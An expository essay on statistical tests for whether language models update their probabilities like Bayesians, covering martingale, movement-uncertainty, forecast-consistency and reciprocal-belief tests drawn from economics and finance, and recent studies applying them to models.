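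Quantities with no upper limit allow one more test, because the average posterior can't have heavier tails than the prior. Suppose an agent is estimating how many years a volcano will stay quiet. At first, the probability it gives to more than n years halves with each extra year, but after some news this probability falls only as 1/n. At ten years, the probability has risen by a factor of about a hundred, from 0.1% to 10%. At twenty years, it has risen by a factor of about fifty thousand, from one in a million to 5%, and the factor keeps growing with n. If the agent is Bayesian, its prior must have included the average posterior with some fixed weight. Even a weight of one in a thousand would have made the prior probability of more than twenty quiet years at least one in 20,000, but it was one in a million. A smaller weight leads to the same contradiction at a larger n.

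Auditors of language models will rarely be able to use this. They mostly ask models about yes-or-no claims or have them choose from short lists of answers, and few would trust a model to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in 20,000.

### Does the theorem assume too much?

Most of Molavi's assumptions make it easier to show that the agents are irrational. The analyst observes beliefs directly rather than inferring them from actions, observes so many agents that chance doesn't affect the results, and knows the true distribution of the signals. All the agents share a prior and an updating rule. Without these assumptions, the analyst would have even more ways to explain the agents' changes of belief as rational.

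Copies of a language model fit this description better than people do, since they are identical at the start. They can still give different answers to the same prompt, because models usually sample their words partly at random, but these differences don't help the auditor detect flawed reasoning. Molavi notes that a random updating rule is equivalent to a fixed rule with random signals. A theorist could therefore treat each copy's random line of reasoning as private evidence and say that the copy responded to it correctly.

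The result depends on one assumption that favours the agent. The agent may hold any world model, and the analyst never learns what the agent thinks about its signals. Molavi adopts this assumption in keeping with the statistician Leonard Savage, who treated probabilities as purely personal. On this view, an agent can be irrational only in how it revises its probabilities.

Molavi's analyst also sees each agent update only once. Over many updates, it becomes harder to believe in a signal that never arrives. If an agent thinks it has a 44% chance of receiving a signal on each of twenty unrelated questions, it should put the chance of never receiving one at about 1 in 130,000. A person would start to doubt the signal, but a language model that begins every chat afresh has no record of the earlier questions, so it could go on expecting the signal indefinitely. An auditor could test for this by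 asking all twenty questions in one chat and checking whether the model comes to expect the signal less.

### Are the excuses too contrived?

Few auditors would judge an AI rational on the basis of a signal that nobody has ever seen. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) object that results of this kind concern only whether some rationalising signal model exists and hardly restrict what it can be. They want limits on how freely an analyst can explain violations away. In their view, anyone who calls an agent rational despite appearances should have a plausible explanation of why it would hold such beliefs and should spell out what else that explanation predicts. Their own explanation is that the agent doesn't fully trust its source.

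That seems right as a standard for auditors, but the theorem still holds. Someone who dismisses the unseen signal as far-fetched is relying on a judgement about what the agent could plausibly believe, because the recorded beliefs are consistent with that signal and so can't rule it out.

Judgements like this can also be wrong. Suppose a model gives a rumoured merger a 20% chance. It raises this to 30% if a newspaper reports that the companies are in talks, and to 25% if a newspaper reports that they aren't. Rising in both cases can be rational, though it looks absurd, because newspapers seldom write about mergers that nobody suspects, so either report is evidence of a merger. The model is a consistent Bayesian if it gave each report a 20% chance and no report a 60% chance, and would have dropped to 15% if there were no report. An auditor would never see that drop, because every question in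 the audit includes a report.

Some of these excuses are more plausible than others. If an agent always moves from p up to q, the excuse holds only if the agent gave the unseen signal a probability of at least 1 − p/q. For an agent that always goes from 50% to 51%, that minimum is about 2%, which is plausible. For one that always goes from 1% to 90%, it is about 99%, so the agent must have been almost sure of receiving evidence that never came. Reporting this minimum would be like Shiller's calculation of how far discount rates would have had to swing.

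Auditors can also choose a family of plausible world models and work out what all its members have in common. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2026), in *Forecasts and Conditionally I.I.D. Models*, do this for agents who think they are learning about a stable process, such as a coin with an unknown bias, using only the agent's forecasts of the next outcome. With two tosses, the forecasts fit such a belief if and only if heads-then-tails is as probable as tails-then-heads, and each outcome makes a repeat more likely. An agent that gives heads 60% at first and 70% after one head must therefore give it 45% after one tail, because 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.4 × 0.45. If it instead gives heads only 50% after a head, no belief about the coin's bias can justify that forecast. The agent might still have a different model in mind, such as drawing cards from a pack without putting them back, where each red card makes another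 red one less likely.

### Asking the agent what it expects to believe

Molavi's agents can hold any signal model because the analyst never asks them about it. Bohren and Hauser consider an analyst who also observes the agent's forecast of its own future belief. In an audit, this would mean asking the AI, before showing it the evidence, how likely it is to end up at each level of confidence.

An updating rule is usually consistent with many signal models. Suppose two agents start at 50% and end up at 20%, 50% or 80%, depending on the evidence. One might expect each extreme result 10% of the time, so that it will probably learn nothing, while the other expects each 45% of the time. Both agents' expected final belief is 50%, and both respond to any given piece of evidence in the same way, but they would disagree about whether the evidence was worth waiting for.

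According to Bohren and Hauser's main theorem, a single signal model can account for both the forecast and the updates if and only if they meet two conditions. The forecast has to average out to the prior, and the posteriors that the agent expects have to be the ones that actually arise, though it can be wrong about how often. When both conditions hold, only one signal model fits, apart from differences between signals that lead to the same posterior. For a claim H and a signal s,

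$$\hat P(s\mid H)=\frac{P(H\mid s)\times\hat P(s)}{P(H)}$$

where the hats mark what the agent believes about the signal, and P̂(s) is the forecast probability of ending up at the belief that s produces. This is just Bayes' rule solved for the likelihood, but it turns a hidden assumption into something the auditor can calculate.

If the people who all went from 50% to 90% forecast that they will certainly end up at 90%, they already expect to be more confident than they are, and no signal model can justify that. Bohren and Hauser prove more generally that an agent whose updates lean one way on average, and who predicts this accurately, can't be a Bayesian with a correct prior. If the people instead forecast a 56% chance of ending at 90% and a 44% chance of ending at 0%, Molavi would still count them as Bayesians. Bohren and Hauser would not, because they exclude "fake signals", which the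 agent expects but which have no chance of occurring. They describe this exclusion as mainly technical, and a signal with a real chance of one in a million would get around it. Under either definition, the auditor now has a prediction to test. If the forecast covered many separate claims, the auditor can count how many end at 0%.

### Forecasts and the move from 20% to 30%

A forecast could also help explain why the model moved to 30% when the auditor expected 50%. Before the model sees the report, the auditor asks it what it will believe afterward. The table shows what each explanation predicts and the beliefs the model will actually reach after a confirmation or a denial.

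| | Forecast before the report | Average of the forecast | Actual belief after a confirmation or a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts the source | 42% chance of 30%, otherwise 13% | 20% | 30% or 13% |
| Low prior | 26% chance of 30%, otherwise 3% | 10% | 30% or 3% |
| Underweights evidence without knowing it | 32% chance of 50%, otherwise 6% | 20% | 30% or 13% |
| Underweights evidence and knows it | 32% chance of 30%, otherwise 13% | 18% | 30% or 13% |

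The distrustful model satisfies both of Bohren and Hauser's conditions. With its numbers, the formula gives a source that confirms true claims 63% of the time and false ones 37% of the time, which is exactly the partial trust that the explanation assumed. The low-prior model can be identified by its average, which equals the 10% prior it actually used rather than the 20% it stated. The third model underweights evidence, but its forecast doesn't account for this. It predicts that it will reach 50% or 6% and never reaches either, so no signal model can reconcile its forecast with its updates.

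The model whose forecast accounts for its underweighting of evidence is much harder to detect. Its forecast averages 18% instead of 20%, and the ordinary variation in a model's answers could easily hide a gap that small. If its forecast matched the distrustful model's, Bohren and Hauser's result implies that the two would be indistinguishable by their behaviour in this setting, because the forecast and the updating rule together determine everything that a signal model contributes to behaviour.

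All of this depends on the forecast coming from the same beliefs as the updates, which is doubtful even for people. In experiments reported in *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), participants reacted too little to signals when judging the underlying state of things, and too much to the same signals when predicting future outcomes. The experimenters attribute most of the difference to people using different mental shortcuts for the two tasks. The participants were predicting outcomes, not their own future beliefs, but a language model could easily have a similar split. It might work out the textbook answer of 50% or 6% when asked for a forecast, then respond to the actual report as it would to any other text. The auditor would find that the forecast and the update are inconsistent, but would still have to decide whether the model reasons badly about evidence or is merely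 bad at predicting itself.

Language models make one part of this easier. A person who has just predicted a move to 30% may feel obliged to make it, but an auditor can get the forecast from one copy of a model and give the evidence to other copies without the forecast. However, the forecast and the updates then come from separate chats, where Filbry and colleagues found that models' probabilities were least consistent with one another.

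## Tests that need no knowledge of the evidence

Asking an agent to forecast its own beliefs reveals its signal model, but only if the agent is good at predicting itself. Other tests need only the beliefs that an agent reports over time, with no record of what it saw in between. They rely on the fact that a Bayesian doesn't expect the next piece of evidence to move its belief up or down on average. Economists developed these tests for people and markets, and researchers now apply them to language models.

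### Why changes of belief should be unpredictable

A Bayesian's expected posterior equals its prior, as noted earlier, and the proof is short. Let H be a claim and s any signal the agent might receive next. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief after s will be P(s | H) × P(H) / P(s). To find the belief it expects to hold, weight each of these posteriors by the probability of its signal and add them up:

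$$\sum_s P(s)\,P(H\mid s)=\sum_s P(s\mid H)\,P(H)=P(H)$$

The P(s) terms cancel. The last step holds because the agent is sure to receive one of the signals (hearing nothing counts as a signal), so the probabilities P(s | H) add up to 1. A quantity is called a *martingale* if its expected next value equals its present value, as with a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

The signals have dropped out of the result, which is why it looks so useful to an auditor. Rises and falls should balance at every level of belief and after every history, so beliefs that tend to fall whenever they are above 70% would break the rule. With π for the belief at each time and f for anything the auditor can calculate from the beliefs so far,

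$$E\big[f(\pi_0,\dots,\pi_t)\,(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)\big]=0$$

Each choice of f gives a different test. But the expectation in both formulas uses the agent's own probabilities, which the auditor can't see, so the auditor has to average over what actually happened instead.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin turned this property into an easily interpreted test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021). They define the *movement* of a series of beliefs as the sum of its squared changes, and the *uncertainty* of a belief π as π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Beliefs move too much if they keep changing without becoming more certain, and too little if they reach certainty with hardly any movement.

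The proof for a single change takes one line of algebra:

$$(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2-\big[\pi_t(1-\pi_t)-\pi_{t+1}(1-\pi_{t+1})\big]=(2\pi_t-1)(\pi_t-\pi_{t+1})$$

The left side is movement minus uncertainty reduction. On the right side, the agent knows 2π − 1 before the change, and the other factor has an expected value of zero by the martingale property. The product therefore has an expected value of zero too, and summing over the steps extends the result to a series of any length.

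Suppose someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and reports the probability that both will be heads, starting at 25%. The four sequences are equally likely:

| Tosses | Belief in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, also 3/16, and it falls to zero by the end. If the person instead learned both results at once, the belief would jump to 100% a quarter of the time (a movement of 9/16) and otherwise fall to 0% (a movement of 1/16), so the average would again be 3/16. A Bayesian with this prior who eventually learns the answer has the same expected movement however the news arrives.

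A single volatile series can be enough to reject Bayesian updating. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who correctly starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement (the sum of squared changes in belief) above 2.07, and six swings between 20% and 80% exceed that. Low movement in one series doesn't show whether the updating was Bayesian. If a politician will win unless they make a gaffe, a Bayesian observer's confidence can creep from 50% to 100% over a hundred quiet days, with a total movement of about 0.003.

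The test also can't detect a flawed change that starts from a belief of exactly 50%, because the factor 2π − 1 is zero there. The thousand people who all went from 50% to 90% would pass, because their movement and their reduction in uncertainty are both 0.16. A cruder test, which only checks whether the average change is zero, would catch them.

### Forecasters, baseball and betting

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Excess movement seems to have been a stable trait, because among the more active forecasters, the amount in one half of the year correlated at 0.71 with the amount in the other half.

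The second dataset came from FanGraphs, a baseball website whose algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play by looking up how often teams won from similar positions in the past. Over 11,753 games, its probabilities moved 7% less than uncertainty fell. Augenblick and Rabin suggest several causes. Baseball may have changed so that fairly safe leads are now safer, in which case the algorithm has an outdated world model. The algorithm may also leave out relevant information about earlier plays. Suppose a team always wins after leading 2–0, but teams leading 2–1 win only 75% of the time. An algorithm that uses only the current score will drop from 100% to 75% when the other side scores, although a probability of 100% should never fall. Its probabilities can be *well calibrated*, meaning that 75% of the teams to which it gives a 75% chance go on to win, and still break Bayes'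 rule from one play to the next.

The third dataset covered more than seven million bets placed during matches on Betfair, a British betting exchange. Prices moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% excluding the smallest trades. Augenblick and Rabin call this a "joint test" because it tests whether beliefs are Bayesian while assuming that betting prices are beliefs. Augenblick and Lazarus's later work on option prices uses the same idea.

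### The Martingale Score

In December 2025, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, proposed a related test for language models. They fit a straight line through a model's changes of belief, using the belief it started from:

$$\Delta b=\beta_0+\beta_1\,b_{\text{prior}}+\text{error}$$

The score is the slope β₁, which should be zero for a Bayesian. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment* and compare to confirmation bias in people. A negative slope means beliefs tend to return towards the middle. The test is closely related to Augenblick and Rabin's, because when beliefs don't drift up or down overall, a positive slope implies too little movement and a negative slope too much.

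He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. Some asked for forecasts of events after the models' training. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. The rest asked whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Their instructions encouraged self-criticism, one-sidedness or neither.

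With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the forum's opinions. A score of 0.1 means that if a model starts at 80% on one question and 30% on another, each step of reasoning will widen the gap between the two beliefs by about five percentage points. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest scores. In debates about forecasts, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

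The three exceptions all came from paper reviews in which the model had been told to argue only for its existing view. This is odd, because that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment. Two of the three scores were significantly negative.

### A flawless updater with a score of 2

Suppose a model is too cautious. It gives a 60% probability to one group of claims, of which 80% are true, and 40% to another group of the same size, of which 20% are true. It then sees conclusive evidence about every claim and moves to 100% or 0%, exactly as Bayes' rule requires. In the first group its average belief rises from 60% to 80%, and in the second it falls from 40% to 20%. The slope is therefore

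$$\frac{0.20-(-0.20)}{0.60-0.40}=2$$

This is about eight times the highest score that He and colleagues found for any model, even though this model's only flaw is that it started out underconfident.

When the evidence is conclusive, the final belief matches the truth, so the score depends only on how well calibrated the prior was. An overconfident model, by contrast with the cautious one, appears to overreact. If it assigns 80% where the true probability is 60%, and 20% where it is 40%, its score is −0.67. The movement test goes wrong in the same way, with movement 17% too low for the cautious model and 75% too high for the overconfident one.

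The auditor's error was to replace the model's own expectation with a real-world average. Under the cautious model's probabilities, its 60% would average out at 60%, so the martingale property held. The auditor averaged over the real world, where 80% of those claims were true. He et al. cite Molavi for the view that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality, but by Molavi's theorem, a Bayesian with a false signal model can produce almost any real-world average.

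In their standard case, Augenblick and Rabin explicitly assume a Bayesian whose prior "matches the objective ex-ante probability". They simulated an agent that updated flawlessly but started at 60% when it should have started at 50%. With a hundred series of beliefs, their test rejected it 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. They suggest this low sensitivity to a wrong prior could be an advantage for researchers who care more about flawed reasoning than bad priors.

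That insensitivity doesn't extend to more extreme priors, because the factor 2π − 1 grows as beliefs move away from 50%. Forecasters who say 80% about events that happen 75% of the time, and then simply learn the answers, will show 19% too much movement. Augenblick and Rabin found almost exactly this excess in their volunteers. Slight initial overconfidence could therefore account for the average result by itself, though this doesn't show that the volunteers updated well.

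A wrong view of the source causes the same trouble as a wrong prior. Suppose one claim in five is true, the source is right 80% of the time, and the model moves from 20% to 30% on a report that should have moved it to 50%. Over many such claims, the model's movement will be 39% of its reduction in uncertainty, whether it underweights evidence or distrusts the source and updates perfectly. If a low working prior explains the result, the figure is 31%. The auditor learns that something is wrong but not which of these faults is responsible.

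He and colleagues have evidence against the idea that their scores come from cautious models moving sensibly towards the truth. For forecasts, they compared the size of each Martingale Score with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Models with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those at about 0.04 did worse. Cautious models should have become more accurate, so entrenchment seems the better explanation for the forecasting results.

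But this check needs outcomes, and the Martingale Score was attractive because it needed none. For the paper reviews, He and colleagues could not show the same link with accuracy, which they attribute to noisy acceptance decisions. The forum's opinions had the highest scores but no outcomes, and it's not clear what it would mean for a prior to be right on average about whether an opinion is correct.

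### Which questions to ask

Even a perfectly calibrated model can fail if the auditor chooses questions badly. Suppose an auditor wants clear answers and uses only claims that turned out to be true. After conclusive evidence, every belief goes to 100%, so a belief that started at 90% rises by 10 points and one that started at 30% rises by 70. The slope of the change against the starting belief is −1, and the model seems to overreact badly. The same happens if the auditor keeps only disputed questions, and half of them turn out to be true whatever the starting belief.

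Some imbalances are harmless. If a forecasting site's questions usually resolve as "no" and a model's starting beliefs don't reflect this, its beliefs will drift downwards. The constant β₀ absorbs that drift as long as the drift is the same for high and low starting beliefs. A mix of topics can also hide errors, because a model that is underconfident about sport and overconfident about politics may have a slope of zero on a test with enough questions about both.

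An auditor also needs more questions than it might seem, because the martingale property allows large surprises that cancel out in the long run, and questions about the same few months tend to share their surprises. One war or financial crisis can push hundreds of forecasts the same way. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this by treating the errors in forecasts of the same event as related. A set of 593,218 forecasts about 291 events is therefore much less informative than the same number of independent forecasts.

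### Noise in the reported beliefs

Suppose a model believes 70% throughout, but the auditor reads 75% the first time and 70% the second. The belief seems to have fallen from a high starting point. If the auditor reads 65% first, it seems to have risen from a lower one. Random errors in reading beliefs therefore push the slope below zero, and they also create movement where there was none. If σ² is the variance of the error,

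$$\text{slope}=\frac{-\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\pi)+\sigma^2},\qquad \text{excess movement per step}=2\sigma^2$$

for an agent whose true slope and excess movement are zero. With errors of about five percentage points, each step gains 0.005 of false movement. If uncertainty is falling by 0.02 per step, a flawless agent will seem to move 25% too much.

Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much measurement error adds to movement and judged it too small to explain their forecasters' excess movement, which would have required a typical error of 13 points in reports around 50%. They added that if someone's real beliefs change at random, the excess movement is a fault in the person, not the measurement. When a language model gives different answers to the same prompt, an auditor has to decide whether the model's beliefs are changing at random or the measurement is noisy.

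In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected both tests for noise. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tasks such as finding the best combination of ingredients for a chemical reaction. The models chose experiments in batches, saw the results and chose again. After each round, another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient was to be in the best combination.

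Akke and colleagues corrected the slope by replacing the current belief with the previous one, whose reading error is unrelated to the latest change. They corrected movement by estimating the noise from the tendency of successive changes to reverse, since a reading error pushes one change and the next in opposite directions. This second correction is cautious because it also removes any real overreaction that the model later reverses. They checked both corrections on a simulated Bayesian with noisy reports. Its uncorrected slope was −0.035, enough to make it appear to overreact, and its corrected slope was indistinguishable from zero.

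After the correction, all five models still overreacted, even when Akke and colleagues disguised the chemistry as a puzzle about cars, animals and trees. The models' beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models read too much into new data, but an overconfident prior would also fit these results. A model that starts out too sure which ingredient is best will, on average, become less sure as results arrive, with the largest drop at the start.

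Noise of this kind can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, since it pushes slopes down. However, their scores may partly measure how GPT-4o responds to other models' arguments. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and supplied a probability before the first step and after every step, but it was instructed to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". If a model lists four reasons for "yes", a reader who treats them as independent pieces of evidence will grow more confident with each, even if the model had made up its mind before it began. Other judges, including two people, gave broadly similar ratings, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. The ratings are therefore reliable as readings of the text, but the text may not show what the model believed.

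### Belief change without new evidence

He et al. studied models that reasoned without receiving new information between their first and last beliefs. An ideal Bayesian in that position wouldn't change its mind, because it would already have drawn every conclusion from what it knew. Real reasoners do learn from thinking, as people do when they multiply two large numbers on paper, so the Martingale Score requires only that they be unable to predict the direction of the change.

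That is reasonable, since a model that foresaw the change could make it at once. But a quick first answer may be cautious because the model hasn't yet worked anything out. Suppose that, once it does the work, four in five of its 60% answers prove correct and four in five of its 40% answers prove wrong. Its score will again be 2, even though the thinking was worthwhile. In He and colleagues' experiments, reasoning brought beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average.

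A test can avoid assumptions about the real world by averaging over the model's own predictions. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, did this in an early study of *in-context learning*, a model's ability to learn a pattern from examples in its prompt. Suppose a drug trial has results for 50 patients out of 100, and a model fills in the other 50 one at a time. If the order of the patients doesn't matter, the model's average prediction for patient 100 should be the same as for patient 51. Any drift means that the model has updated on results it made up, an effect that Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucinations".

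Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 on simulated coin tosses, numbers drawn from a bell curve and a toy medical dataset. After 50 coin tosses, most models showed no significant drift over the next 25 but drifted more often over the next 100. With the bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. They concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

The test by Falck and colleagues works even if the model's prior is wrong, but it requires the model to believe that the order of the results is irrelevant. The researchers knew it was irrelevant because they had generated the data, while the models saw only a list of results in a prompt. A model that suspects a person made up the list, or that the coin is wearing down, can coherently expect later tosses to differ from earlier ones.

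The failures may also matter little in practice. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models aren't exactly Bayesian and measure how much worse this makes their predictions, in bits (one bit is the information in a fair coin toss). After 256 examples, two Qwen2.5 models did between 0.011 and 0.039 bits worse per prediction than an ideal Bayesian. Much of the models' sensitivity to order came from how they track each word's position in the text.

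Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coin tosses. They had a small Llama model answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. It received no new information about the question, yet its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers before settling. When Kim and colleagues first showed the model five answers that it had given independently, most of the drift disappeared. An auditor who takes a model's first reply as its prior may therefore record a change of belief that would have happened without any evidence.

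## Sound updating from a wrong starting point

An agent that updates correctly can still fail a martingale test if it starts out too cautious or too confident. The same problem arises in markets, because investors also begin with imperfect knowledge. In the 1990s the economist Peter Bossaerts found a property of Bayesian beliefs that holds for any prior. Auditors can use it to check an agent's updating without assuming that its prior was right.

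### Patterns that nobody could have used

*Learning, Asset-Pricing Tests, and Market Efficiency* (Lewellen and Shanken, 2002) shows how easily learning can be mistaken for irrationality. In its simplest model, a company's dividends vary at random around a fixed average. Investors don't know the average, so they estimate it from the dividends they have seen. If they care only about expected returns, the price they will pay is the average dividend so far divided by the interest rate.

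Suppose the true average is $5 a year and the interest rate is 5%, so that fully informed investors would pay $100. By luck, the first four dividends average $6, and the price is $120. Investors expect another $6, which would leave the price where it is. In fact the next dividend will be $5 on average, which brings the running average down to $5.80 and the price down to $116. With d for the true average, d̄ for the average of the first t dividends and r for the interest rate, the expected change in price is

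$$E(p_{t+1}-p_t)=\frac{d-\bar d_t}{r\,(t+1)}$$

If an economist could replay this history many times, the share would return less than 1% on average in the year after a price of $120, and about 11% in the year after a price of $80. Nobody could have made money from this pattern at the time, even though investors seem to overreact to a few good or bad dividends. A price of $120 is too high only if the true average dividend is below $6, and investors had no way of knowing that. Lewellen and Shanken's investors even know that high prices tend to come before low returns, but they can't tell whether today's price is high.

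The pattern appears because every replay has the same true average. If the averages varied across companies as investors expected, the errors would cancel out. An auditor is in the same position as the economist with the replays when they ask an AI many questions that depend on one unknown quantity, such as the success rate of a new drug.

In simulations loosely based on US data, Lewellen and Shanken found that these effects could be large. They claimed that many tests of market efficiency can't distinguish irrational investors from rational ones who are still learning, but didn't claim that learning explains any particular anomaly.

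### Dropping the correct prior

Bossaerts (1998), in *The Dynamics Of Equity Prices In Fallible Markets*, distinguished correct updating from accurate initial beliefs, both of which economists demand of an efficient market. He considered only correct updating a matter of rationality, which he called "purely a property of learning, and not of beliefs." Investors in a new industry, for example, can't know how often its companies will fail.

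Bossaerts proved that there is still something to test without the second demand. If the market has a correct signal model, there are series of prices that no prior can explain. The test uses only claims that turned out to be true.

Let π be the agent's belief in such a claim, so that the odds against it are (1 − π)/π. When a signal s arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by P(s | ¬H)/P(s | H). Among true claims, the signal arrives with probability P(s | H), so the average multiplier is

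$$\sum_s P(s\mid H)\times\frac{P(s\mid\neg H)}{P(s\mid H)}=\sum_s P(s\mid\neg H)=1$$

The prior doesn't appear anywhere in this sum. The odds against a true claim therefore stay the same on average, however badly the agent misjudged them at the start. Since 1/π is just these odds plus one, it stays the same too:

$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{t+1}}\;\middle|\;H\text{ is true}\right]=\frac{1}{\pi_t}$$

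Take a belief of 20%, so that 1/π is 5, and a source that is right 80% of the time. After a confirmation the belief is 50% and its reciprocal is 2. After a denial the belief is 1/17 and its reciprocal is 17. Among true claims, the average is

$$0.8\times 2+0.2\times 17=5$$

An agent that starts at 40% instead will move to 8/11 or 1/7. The reciprocals are 1.375 and 7. Their average, weighted 80% and 20%, is 2.5, which is the reciprocal of 40%. At least one of these two agents has the wrong prior, but both pass the test.

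Belief in true claims rises on average, so an ordinary martingale test would be invalid if it kept only those claims. Taking the reciprocal of the belief offsets this rise exactly, because it gives great weight to the few cases where belief in a true claim falls towards zero.

The benefit is clearest with the underconfident model that had a Martingale Score of 2 after conclusive evidence. If it instead gets a report from the 80% source and updates correctly, its score will be about 0.7, which would still suggest severe entrenchment. But among the true claims it rated at 60%, the average of 1/π is 1.67 both before and after the report, so it passes Bossaerts's test.

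The test also works for questions with more than two answers. The reciprocal of the learner's belief in the true answer is a martingale if the learner has the correct likelihoods (Bossaerts, 2004, *Filtering Returns for Unspecified Biases in Priors when Testing Asset Pricing Theory*).

### What the tests found in markets

Bossaerts first tried the test on a small online market run by the University of Iowa. Each month, traders could buy one contract that paid $1 if Microsoft's share price ended above a set level, and another that paid $1 if it didn't. A contract's price is roughly the market's probability for the event. Over sixteen months, the contracts that eventually won gained 9.7% a day on average, partly because Bossaerts had selected the winners. He then divided each price change by the later price instead of the earlier one, which gives an average of zero if 1/price doesn't change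 on average. The result was −3.2% a day with a standard error of 2.2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Bossaerts also studied options on the S&P 500 index from 1991 to 1995. These pay a variable amount or nothing, so he weighted each adjusted return by the final payment. Price changes across all the options were easy to predict, since an option's next daily change was about ten cents higher for each extra dollar in its price. This pattern resembles what He and colleagues call entrenchment in language models, and an efficient market shouldn't show it. But among the 40 series that ended with a payment, the adjusted return averaged only 0.4%. Bossaerts concluded that the market started with biased priors but updated them correctly.

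That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the standard error was 11.4 percentage points, so even an average of 20% would not have been statistically significant. The adjusted returns on the cheapest options were also partly predictable, which suggests a problem.

Later studies with more data reached similar conclusions. *Expectations and learning in Iowa* (Bondarenko and Bossaerts, 2000) found that traders in the Iowa markets followed Bayes' rule, although their beliefs didn't match how often events really happened. *IPO Post-Issue Markets* (Bossaerts and Hillion, 2001) followed 4,848 American companies after they first sold shares to the public. Investors initially misjudged the companies' chances of failure, but their later learning was consistent with Bayes' rule and a correct signal model, except for shares first sold for less than $6. In a 1997 version of the study, the market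 clearly overreacted to news about low-priced issues.

Bossaerts and Hillion still needed a pricing model to adjust for risk, so they had not entirely escaped the joint hypothesis problem.

### Distrust and underweighting still look alike

The derivation cancels P(s | H), the true frequency of a signal, against the agent's own estimate of it. If the two differ, nothing cancels. Suppose an agent treats the 80% source as right only 60% of the time. From 20%, it moves to 3/11 after a confirmation and to 1/7 after a denial, and among true claims the average reciprocal is

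$$0.8\times 3.67+0.2\times 7\approx 4.33$$

The average of 4.33 is below 5, which indicates an agent that reacts too little. An agent that reacts too much has an average above 5. For example, one that treats the same source as right 90% of the time averages about 8.6. But an agent that trusts the source fully and gives its reports only 29% of their proper weight would also move to 3/11 or 1/7 and average 4.33, so the test can't distinguish a false signal model from a faulty updating rule.

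It does help with the model that moved from 20% to 30%. The table shows the average of 1/π among true claims for each of the three explanations, assuming the source really is right 80% of the time.

| | Stated at the start | After one report | After two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor expects | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Underweights evidence | 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Distrusts the source | 5 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
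| Low prior | 5 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

The low-prior model appears to overreact to the first report because it wasn't actually updating from its stated 20%. After that, its average is constant. An auditor who ignores the first change and tests only later ones will find no fault with this model and still detect the flaws in the other two.

The auditor doesn't need to know how reliable the source is, because the test uses the reports that actually arrived. If the source in the example is right only 63% of the time, whatever its stated reliability, the distrustful model will average 5 and pass. The underweighting model will too, because its two mistakes cancel out.

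Markets offer many examples of correct updating from a false signal model. In a theoretical model by Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang (2013), traders apply Bayes' rule consistently but overestimate the precision of their private information. The resulting returns are predictable and can show short-run momentum and long-run reversals, as in real markets. Bossaerts's test does not allow for this kind of error, because he relaxed only the assumption about priors.

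### Running the test on an AI's forecasts

Suppose an auditor asks a model every week for the probability of each of several hundred events and waits until all of them are resolved. For each event that happened, the auditor divides each week's probability by the next week's. A move from 20% to 50% gives 0.4, and a move from 20% to 1/17 gives 3.4. If the model interprets its evidence correctly and updates correctly on it, these ratios will average 1, whatever probabilities it started with. The auditor can also check whether anything known before an update, such as the topic or the current probability, predicts which ratios will be high.

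False claims need a separate test, using the probability the agent gave to "no", because the test on true claims checks only what the agent expects to see when a claim is true. Suppose an agent knows that a source confirms 80% of true claims but thinks it also confirms 40% of false ones, when the real figure is 20%. If the agent starts at 20% belief in each claim, the reciprocal of its updated belief averages exactly 5 among true claims, as it should, so it passes. Among false claims, the reciprocal of its updated belief in "no" should average 1.25 but averages 1.17, so it fails. Pooling the two groups could hide a mistake like this.

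The auditor also has to stop before the answer becomes known, because once news confirms a true claim, 1/π falls to 1 and stays there. Even news that settles only some questions distorts the result. If a fifth of false claims are conclusively disproved, a flawless agent's odds against the true claims will fall by a fifth on average, because true claims are never disproved.

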